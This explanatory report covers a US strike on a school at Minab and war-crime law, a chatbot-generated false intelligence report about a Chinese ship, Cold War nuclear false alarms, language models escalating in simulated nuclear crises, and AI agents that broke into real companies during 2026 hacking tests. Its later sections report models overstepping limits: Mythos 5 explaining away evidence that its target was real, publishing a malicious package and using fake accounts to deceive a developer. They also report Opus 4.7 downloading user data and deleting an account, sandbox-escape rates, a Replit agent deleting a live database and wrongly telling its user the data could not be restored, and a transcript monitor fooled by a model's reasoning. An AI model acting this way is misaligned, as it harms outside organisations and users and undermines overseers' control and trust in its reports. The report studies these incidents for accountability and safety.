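A separate rule, called distinction, allows attacks only on military targets. In the American view, a commander who reasonably and in good faith believes that a target is military has complied, even if the belief turns out to be wrong. Verification therefore matters under this rule too, because it is hard to call a belief reasonable when it rests on an old label that nobody compared with a current picture.

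A state that breaks these rules owes reparation to the victims. But a breach does not automatically make anyone a war criminal, since that also depends on what the person knew or intended.

### What the UN mission found

On 17 September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. Sara Hossain, a jurist from Bangladesh, chairs the mission, a group of independent experts that the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022. The experts interviewed 73 people for the report and studied satellite images, photographs and video. The US government did not answer their requests for information. In the same report, the mission accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity against its own people, so its findings are hard to dismiss as biased towards Iran.

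The UN mission has no power to prosecute, and its standard of proof is much lower than a criminal trial's (CNA, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026).

The mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building and had not strayed from the base next door. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article on the news site Antiwar.com, begins by saying that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building". That is accurate about the building, but it could suggest that the planners knew children were inside. According to the passages Anzalone quotes, the mission found recklessness. It described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" and thought the most likely explanation was reliance on outdated intelligence.

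The mission classified the strike as an indiscriminate attack, although the missiles hit exactly where their planners aimed. In law, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, however accurate the weapon. On this reasoning, someone who fires at a building without properly establishing what it is has not directed the attack at a military objective. The opposing view is that the planners had a specific objective in mind, the naval base, and were mistaken about its boundaries.

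Iranian officials allege that the strike was deliberate. In an opinion piece for Al Jazeera, *Minab* (2026), the Iranian diplomat Ali Bahreini claimed that it was a message meant to spread terror and that the repeated hits proved intent. Repeated hits are good evidence that the military wanted to destroy the building but poor evidence that it knew the building was a school, because a planner who believed it was part of a base might also have assigned it several missiles.

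### Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime

International lawyers disagree about this. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilian objects, and it generally requires intent and knowledge for criminal responsibility. Just Security concluded in March that a mistake based on an old database entry falls well short of that standard, provided nobody in the chain knew about the school. The United States has not joined the court, but many of its allies have, so the statute influences how those allies would judge the case.

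Customary law may set a lower standard. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over attacks on civilians in besieged Sarajevo. It held that "wilfully" attacking civilians covers reckless attacks but not merely negligent ones. The UN mission likewise found that the United States had acted wilfully because it had been reckless.

There are two main objections to the mission's approach. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (2021), a law journal article, notes that the case for recklessness typically relies on rulings by international tribunals, although states keep the main responsibility for trying wartime offences. The second objection is that Additional Protocol I treats an indiscriminate attack as a grave breach only if the attacker knows that it will cause excessive civilian harm, so being aware of a risk is not enough.

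Part of the disagreement comes from the meaning of "intentionally". Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016), about an American attack on a hospital in Afghanistan, explains that lawyers in common-law countries usually take the word to mean purpose or knowledge. Some lawyers trained in continental Europe and other civil-law systems also include recklessness. An American prosecutor and a European one could therefore agree on every fact about the Minab strike and still disagree about whether it was a war crime.

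Even if recklessness is enough, someone must have been aware of the risk. The 2019 analyst knew about the school but apparently had no part in choosing the target. If the former DIA analyst is right, the agency's leaders knew many records were old, though perhaps not this one. If CNN's report is correct, the commanders who approved the strikes may have seen warnings about old data. That would be the best evidence of recklessness, because they would have gone ahead after being told the information might be wrong. Just Security's more cautious analysis, published before CNN's report, said the commanders' liability would depend partly on whether anyone had specifically warned them. A general warning about Iranian targets is weaker than a warning about this building, but it should have been enough to make someone check.

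The public evidence makes it hard to deny that the DIA and Central Command were negligent. It is reasonable to suspect recklessness, but that suspicion rests on leaked accounts of what people were told. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

American military law offers a more practical route to a conviction. Dereliction of duty is an offence under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, and negligence is enough. A prosecutor would need to prove that a service member had a duty to verify the target, knew or should have known about it, and failed to carry it out. The article does not cover civilians, including the defence secretary and civilian analysts at the DIA. A conviction would also require evidence against a particular person, such as a record of who last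 reviewed the building and which images that person saw. The Pentagon's investigators were in the best position to collect that evidence, and their findings remain secret.

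## A false intelligence report about a Chinese ship, and earlier false alarms

An outdated database entry put the Minab school on a target list. Later in the same war, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because an AI chatbot had made an error. Officials stopped the operation, and nobody was hurt. The incident became public in September, when Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

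### How a chatbot's answer became an intelligence report

In spring 2026 an analyst in US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intelligence from intercepted communications and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that this format apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence.

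Just before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely. They found only then that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and not all of them confirmed every detail. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes passages that show which source said what.

| Point | Basis |
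|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two sources, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| Which chatbot the analyst used | Unknown |
| What the ship was carrying, and whether it posed a threat | CNN could not establish this |
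| How the chatbot went wrong, and who caught the error | Unknown |

Menon (2026), in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, reports that the tool may have been a commercial product or one built for the government. The distinction may matter little, since the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, according to a former senior official who spoke to CNN.

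The reported official responses neither confirm nor deny CNN's account. Schuler writes that the Pentagon and the command's Pacific branch did not respond to CNN, while Raw Story says they declined to comment. A Defense Department official later told The Daily Beast that the military does not discuss specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning" (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). US Central Command did not immediately answer a news agency's questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). All these articles repeat CNN's account, so they don't corroborate it.

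The claim that the episode almost started a war is one person's judgement, and an earlier case suggests otherwise. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port with China's consent and found none. American officials refused to apologise and China was furious, but there was no war. However, an armed boarding during a war is more dangerous than an agreed inspection in port, and China's navy is far stronger than it was in 1993. The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake without AI.

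### Who was at fault

The chatbot's answer was a competence failure, since nothing suggests that anyone wanted a false report. CNN's sources did not describe what the analyst did to check the answer, so it is unclear whether the analyst was negligent. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, thinks the episode looks like a textbook case of automation bias. That is the most likely explanation, but it assumes that the analyst accepted the answer without checking it.

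Commanders had formal authority to intercept the ship, but aircraft and armed personnel had already moved in response to an unchecked chatbot answer before anyone in authority examined its basis. The report's recipients apparently did not know that AI had helped write it, so they had no particular reason to be suspicious.

The military as an organisation was partly at fault. CNN's sources said that different parts of the military use different AI tools, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had published a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI, promising to "unleash experimentation" and remove bureaucratic barriers. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's report that officials defend the hurry by saying the United States must not fall behind China. That is a reason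 to adopt AI quickly, but it doesn't explain why a report could reach commanders without a label showing that AI had written part of it.

The Pentagon's principles already required military AI to be traceable and reliable, so its leaders knew that such systems might lack both qualities. Encouraging their use without a common way to check them looks negligent. Calling it reckless would require evidence that particular leaders knew unverified AI output was reaching operational commanders and let it continue.

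### The nuclear false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

During the Cold War, both superpowers built computer systems to warn of a nuclear attack. These systems used simple automation, not AI, and produced several false alarms, three of which are well documented.

| Date | Machine's output | Cause | Time available | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack on the United States | Training data in the live warning system | Less than half an hour before missiles from Soviet territory would land | Satellites and radars showed no launches |
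| 3 June 1980 | Two missiles launched from submarines, then 200, with the numbers continuing to change | A faulty chip | Perhaps 10 to 15 minutes before submarine missiles would land | Sensors showed nothing, and different command centres saw different numbers |
| 26 September 1983 | One American missile, then four more, heading for the Soviet Union | Sunlight reflected from high clouds | Minutes to advise headquarters; about half an hour before impact | No other sensor confirmed the launches, and five missiles made little sense as a first strike |

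The 1979 alarm appeared on screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and other American command centres. The usual explanation is that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Officers contacted the warning sites directly and concluded within about six minutes that no attack was under way. The military later built a separate test site to keep simulated attacks off the live system.

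In 1980 the fault was in the equipment that sent NORAD's warnings to other headquarters. The equipment constantly tested the line by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip failed and changed some of the zeros to twos. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had detected nothing. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

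Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had less evidence to judge by in 1983. He was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received data from a new satellite system. By his own account, he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction instead of an attack, although Keating repeats the common version, in which he decided not to alert his superiors. Petrov reasoned that the Americans would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Other operators told him they had seen no missiles. Soviet ground radars could not yet have confirmed or ruled out an attack, because a missile on the far side of the world is below their horizon for much of its flight. Petrov later said that he had never been sure, and that he relaxed only when the time for an impact had passed.

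In all these cases, people could check the alarm against evidence that did not depend on the same machine. Independent evidence helps because separate faults seldom coincide. If two unrelated sensors each raise a false alarm on one day in 100, both will do so on the same day only about once in 10,000 days. The analyst's second use of AI reformatted the answer without adding evidence, so the chance of error was at least as high as before.

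The crew of a warning centre had minutes to decide. The people who planned the interception probably had much longer, because a cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers only about 360 nautical miles in a day. An officer could have asked a second analyst to read the manifest without AI, or asked which intercepted message supported the claim about nuclear components. Officials looked at the underlying intelligence only after the aircraft had taken off.

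### Why fluent text hides uncertainty

The 1980 alarm looked like a fault because the number of missiles on the screens jumped up and down, which would not happen in a real attack. A chatbot's mistaken sentence, by contrast, usually looks like a correct one because of how language models write.

The model repeatedly calculates a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and the software picks one. Suppose it has to name some machinery on a ship's manifest, and it gives 55 per cent to "centrifuge", a machine that can enrich uranium, and 45 per cent to "compressor", an ordinary industrial machine. It may then write that the ship is carrying centrifuge parts, in the same words it would use if "centrifuge" had scored 99 per cent. Chatbots normally don't show users these probabilities, which in any case measure how well a word fits the text so far, not the chance that centrifuge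 parts are on board.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that, before the training that turned the model into an assistant, the probabilities it gave its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those answers were right. After that training, they matched much less closely. Newer models may do better, and a user can ask one how confident it is, but the reply is also generated text, and somebody has to test such replies against known answers before relying on them. That is much harder for a chatbot that answers a different question every time than for a radar, whose false alarms engineers can count under known conditions.

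The format of an intelligence report can also mislead readers. American intelligence standards require analysts to explain how uncertain they are and to separate evidence from judgement. A phrase such as "high confidence" is therefore supposed to mean that somebody has weighed the sources. A chatbot asked to write in that format can include the phrase simply because such reports often contain it. No public account shows whether the report on the ship used such language.

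Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad officers always left out the uncertainty behind their data. She said AI makes it much easier to feel confident and much harder to see where the data came from. A human analyst can at least explain which source led to which conclusion. When a chatbot blends a public shipping record with an intercepted message, the reader may not be able to tell which one, if either, supports the claim.

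Sensors can mislead people just as badly when their output has the pattern of a real event. The 1979 training data had that pattern because somebody had designed it to look like a Soviet attack. That false alarm is the closest match to the report on the ship. Neither error was apparent on the screen or page, and people discovered both by checking the original data.

The same problem could affect decisions about nuclear weapons even if AI never controls a launch. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should make the decision to launch, but the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI elsewhere in the system may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. Petrov was able to doubt five dots on a screen, but he might have found it harder to doubt a well-written paragraph explaining why five missiles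 were only the first wave.

### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

A chatbot that misreads a manifest gives people a false fact, but researchers have also studied what happens when a language model recommends or chooses the response to a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, describes an early experiment. Eight copies of the same model played the leaders of eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy chose from a list of actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in three scenarios, one of which began without any conflict.

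They scored each action, with nuclear attack scoring highest at 60 points. All five models tended to escalate, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. In the scenario that began peacefully, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a model safe and helpful, which nobody would sensibly deploy as an adviser. All five models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

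Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to both 214 national security experts and language models. The models' answers broadly agreed with the experts' but could be more aggressive. Changes in the scenario also strongly affected the models' answers.

By 2025, studies had shown that models from different companies behave differently. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recommended escalation less often than some others. Another study that year collected nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both betray. Google's Gemini exploited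 cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when doing so lowered their scores.

Payne, who co-wrote that study, also ran the largest recent experiment on nuclear crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers ranking their severity.

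New Scientist reported that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller one meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games, or 20 of the 21. Attacks with strategic nuclear weapons, the kind that destroy cities, were rare. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

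Deadlines changed the results. Against other models, Claude won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75 per cent of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant certain defeat.

### What the simulations can and cannot predict

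Twenty-one games is a small sample, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. If the games were independent, 20 out of 21 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 76 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. It is less certain that the rate would hold in a different game. Payne's scenarios included threats to a regime's survival and fears of a first strike. Every game produced a winner, 86 per cent of them by a knockout, whereas many real crises end in a compromise that both governments can present as a success. No human players faced the same scenarios under the same rules, so nobody knows how often people would have used a nuclear weapon. The games also had no real consequences, and a model that identifies a scenario as a game may act differently in an actual crisis.

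The models are dated too, since all three companies have released stronger ones, and every game was in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether the cultural associations of another language, such as Japanese, can make a model more restrained. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds situations involving arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

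The experiments are still useful despite these objections. An adviser that becomes far more aggressive when someone adds a deadline is a poor choice for a crisis, because real crises involve many deadlines. The results are better evidence of this kind of instability than of how likely an AI system is to recommend nuclear war.

### Error, strategy or imitation

A nuclear strike in one of these games could be a mistake, a calculated move or a pattern copied from the model's training data. To imitate accidents and unauthorised attacks, Payne's software had a small probability of replacing a model's chosen action with a more severe one and telling only the affected player. The actions in a game were therefore sometimes more severe than those the models chose, but such rare accidents cannot explain nuclear use in nearly every game.

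The effect of deadlines is the best evidence that the models acted strategically. A player with no time limit can wait, but one about to lose on the final turn has little reason to hold back. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed in the direction the rules rewarded. Models also announced peaceful intentions while choosing aggressive actions, and one wrote that its rival "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". The models' stated reasons are weaker evidence than their moves, because a model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice.

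Imitation was easiest to see in the older experiment. When Rivera and colleagues asked the base version of GPT-4 to explain one of its decisions, it reproduced the opening text of *Star Wars*. They suggested that models may tend to escalate because scholars of international relations have written more about how countries escalate than about how they calm a crisis. Payne's models were probably trained on the same scholarship, as well as on many stories from novels and films in which a nuclear crisis goes badly.

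Researchers can test these explanations against one another by changing one thing at a time. If escalation is a calculated response to the rules, it should fall when the rules reward a compromise. If it comes from associations in the training text, it should change when researchers translate the game into another language or rename the weapons, even if the rewards stay the same. Random error should vary between repeated runs of an identical game. Payne's comparison of deadlines resembles the first test, though his scenarios also differed in other ways.

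A model may also combine strategy with imitation, learning from strategists' writing how a ruthless leader behaves and then playing that part skilfully when a game calls for it. That would be misdirected competence if the people using the model wanted peace, but in a game with winners and losers it was arguably doing what Payne had asked. A government setting up an AI adviser would face the same difficulty, because an instruction to protect the country's credibility could lead to very different advice from an instruction to end the crisis.

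## AI agents that entered real companies' systems during tests in 2026

Unlike the language models in the simulated nuclear crises, which made decisions about an invented world, several AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026. Their instructions described a simulation, and no developer wanted the break-ins. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so investigators could read how they responded to signs that a target was real.

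### How a closed test reached the internet

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can hack, partly to decide which safeguards it needs. In a common test, a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic used exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing firm, and ran them without the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. A misconfiguration left the models with internet access, although Anthropic had told them in its prompts that they had none. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

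Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a sealed test through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents on 30 July. In September it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and said that a search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious.

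| Claude model | What it did | How it described its target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Took administrator control of an outsider's system and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise | It used up its computing allowance |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's; in the worst run, downloaded user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access |
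| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library, then used login details leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it | Simulated | Time ran out as it prepared another package |
| Internal research model | Broke into one outside company's system | Simulated, until near the end | It recognised a real company and stopped |

In three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after failing at its assigned task. Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own practice target and tried to end the exercise, but a second configuration error had disabled the stop command. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. The research model lost its target when the test shut that machine down after 24 hours. When Anthropic replayed that moment and offered the model a way to quit without penalty, it quit within four steps every time. Having that option during the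 test would probably have prevented the break-in.

### How Mythos 5 explained away the evidence

Mythos 5's run worried Anthropic most. The model needed an email address to create the account it would use to publish its package. It looked for a phone number to register an email address, tried to find money to pay for the number, and finally found a free email service. Anthropic thought a human participant who had to do all this would probably have realised the software library was real.

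The model wrote that the library's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", and then that uploading the package to a real library would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But in the same passage it decided that it was probably in a simulation. It did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was simulated. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model described them as scripted characters.

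Anthropic tested whether the model could have read the evidence correctly by showing each piece separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but in the original run the model had clearly said so at only 1 per cent of its steps. Some of the gap may exist because the fresh copies had not first read the prompt in which the testers wrongly ruled out internet access.

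Another experiment avoids that problem. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the library was real. The model then said that the target might be real in 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead just as often, in about 45 per cent of replays. Its behaviour hardly changed when its false belief that everything was simulated weakened, so that belief cannot fully explain the behaviour. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet made the model abandon that route every time.

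### Reckless, with no sign of concealment

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. It now found two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The later conclusion is more believable because it rests on many more tests and is less flattering to Anthropic.

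Anthropic's definition of recklessness is looser than the *Model Penal Code*'s, which requires actual awareness of the risk. By analogy, Mythos 5 comes closest to meeting that requirement, because it described the danger and continued.

Opus 4.7's behaviour is closer to negligence. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged permission, and it questioned this in only 1.5 per cent of replays. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission, it acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted. It interacted with the company's systems in about 69 per cent of replays. Adding a notice that access was forbidden cut this to about 23 per cent, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero.

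The research model was more careful. It tested whether the internet was real, although it drew the wrong conclusion, and it stopped when it recognised a real company. But this may have been luck, since the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of cases when Anthropic replayed the run from that point.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models pursued a goal beyond its exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. This is good evidence against intent to harm. The models were working to get the flag, and the damage was a by-product.

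Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described its answer as a private note that its operators would not read. It did so in 27 per cent of those answers, compared with 13 per cent of its answers to ordinary questions. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words also produced hints that Mythos 5 registered the systems as real while writing that they were simulated. Anthropic treats those hints as weak evidence because the tools sometimes produce false information.

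The finding also covers only these four incidents. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model then used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Whatever its reason, the model was deceiving someone outside the test.

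### What Meta, Google and the testing firm said

Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security weakness at another company. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and promised a full retrospective. Gold also repeats a claim from The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model changed the company's internal system.

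Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also in tests run by Irregular. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used login details left in public places in the other two. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said the model stopped once it determined that the companies were real. Google also said the incidents did no damage and it did not consider them misalignment.

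Google may be right, but a model stopping is weak evidence of good judgement. In July, Anthropic found it reassuring that its research model had decided to stop, but later replays showed that the model rarely made the same choice.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the incidents its customers disclosed to the same problem. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that happened to match a real internet address. The firm says the case reveals nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real site was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it. The weak protection explains why the models succeeded, but it doesn't explain why they attacked the site. Irregular's stronger argument is that such incidents are rare, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

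### Dividing the responsibility

The testers' part was a competence failure, and negligence seems a fair description of it. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open, which counts against recklessness, but both had reason to check. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models but still relied largely on a single barrier. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, said she was taken aback that the developers were not watching such tests in real time. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

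A training decision by Anthropic probably also contributed. The company had produced two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised accepting failure when something legitimately blocked a task. Anthropic released the other because its employees found it much more usable and it did only slightly worse on safety tests, a difference within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now calls leaving out the extra training a mistake. By that account the choice was a misjudgement, though Anthropic did put usability ahead of a slight sign of reduced safety.

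The incidents do not fit neatly into Google DeepMind's categories. They were not misuse, because the testers wanted attacks only on practice machines. The open connection and the false prompt suggest a mistake, because both problems lay outside the models, as when nobody told the joking AI about the funeral. But the models then gathered evidence that the prompt was wrong, and Mythos 5 could recognise that evidence when it saw it afresh. Its case is therefore misalignment, at least from the point where it explained the evidence away.

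Opus 4.7 is harder to classify. Nothing it read indicated that the company was off limits, which suggests a mistake, but its later answers showed that it could have worked this out. The research model's run arguably began as a mistake and became misalignment as its bias came to control its actions. The scheme has no category for the testers' error. Structural risk does not fit, because one person could have prevented the break-ins by closing the connection.

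Google and Anthropic reached opposite conclusions about models that had faced similar tests from the same firm. The models may have behaved differently. But Anthropic also called its incidents mainly operational until it ran the replays, so the label may depend partly on how closely a company investigates.

### A deleted database in 2025

A year earlier, in July 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an American software investor who was trying it out. The accident involved no hacking and no confusion about what was real. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without his permission. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating the database an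 agent works on from the one a business relies on.

Replit's agent had a clearer warning than any of Anthropic's four models because its user had explicitly stated the limit. Nothing suggests that the agent was meant to cause damage or gained anything by it, so this too was a competence failure. A company made it possible by giving an error-prone agent the ability to delete live data with only a written instruction as a safeguard.

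Anthropic's experiments suggest that an instruction can become less effective as an AI agent keeps working. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier. The model's own recent activity seemed to outweigh the instruction. Nobody has shown that this happened at Replit.

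### What changed after the incidents

Anthropic paused its outside hacking tests until it had new precautions in place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks an action before it takes effect if a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets online. Partners must now check that the test environment is sealed and the task can be solved. Prompts must list what is in scope and give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than assertions that may be false. Irregular disabled the faulty exercise and expanded its manual reviews. Google said it had worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's procedures.

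Anthropic ran an existing monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, on Mythos 5's run. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat nothing as real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

Anthropic also simulated the situations in two tests to compare its models. One was a hacking exercise with no solution within the permitted limits. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model committed at least one severely harmful act, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. The other test used ordinary programming work that a model could finish only by testing the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in, or by breaking out of it.

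| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful act (hacking exercise) | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox (programming work) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. Results on the sandbox test improved fairly steadily across generations. There was no such trend on the hacking test, where the two newer models did somewhat worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Mythos 5 looks like an exception.

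Replays of the real incidents also gave mixed results. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 had settled on its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23 per cent of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85 per cent and Opus 5 every time. But in replays from a similar point in the research model's run, Opus 5 almost never held back.

Anthropic credits better training for the improvement. XenoSpectrum reports that the UK AI Security Institute disagrees. The rival explanation is that newer models behave well because they realise they are being tested. Anthropic's simulations cannot settle this. Suspicion of a test had the opposite effect in them, as Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 committed severely harmful acts only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The measured rates could therefore be higher or lower than the rates on systems a model believes are real.

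## Experiments that try to tell inconsistent errors from pursuit of a wrong goal

When Anthropic replayed the 2026 break-ins, the same model starting from the same point sometimes attacked a real company and sometimes did not. This inconsistency may help distinguish errors from pursuit of a wrong goal. A system that steadily pursues a wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time, while an unreliable system's mistakes should vary.

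The idea of sorting AI failures this way goes back to a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023). He wrote that humans, the smartest creatures around, are a "hot mess" of inconsistent and self-undermining behaviour, whereas people who fear a misaligned superintelligence usually assume it will be "supercoherent", with everything it does serving one goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into experiments. The researchers, who included Sohl-Dickstein, now at Anthropic, asked how much of a model's unintended behaviour comes from consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, how much from randomness, and how the balance shifts as models grow more capable and tasks get harder.

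### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

The researchers used a standard formula from statistics, in which error equals squared bias plus variance. A bathroom scale has bias if it always reads two kilograms too high, and variance if its reading changes each time the same person steps on it. For an AI model, bias is the gap between its average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average.

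Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if all of its error comes from inconsistency. For a set of questions, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors.

Suppose two systems each answer 60 per cent of questions correctly. One always fails the same 40 per cent, while the other has a 40 per cent chance of failing each question. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a system with probability *p* of answering a question correctly has an average score of *p* on that question. Its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which add up to 1 − *p*, the error rate.

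| System | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same 40 per cent of questions | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Fails every question at random 40 per cent of the time | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
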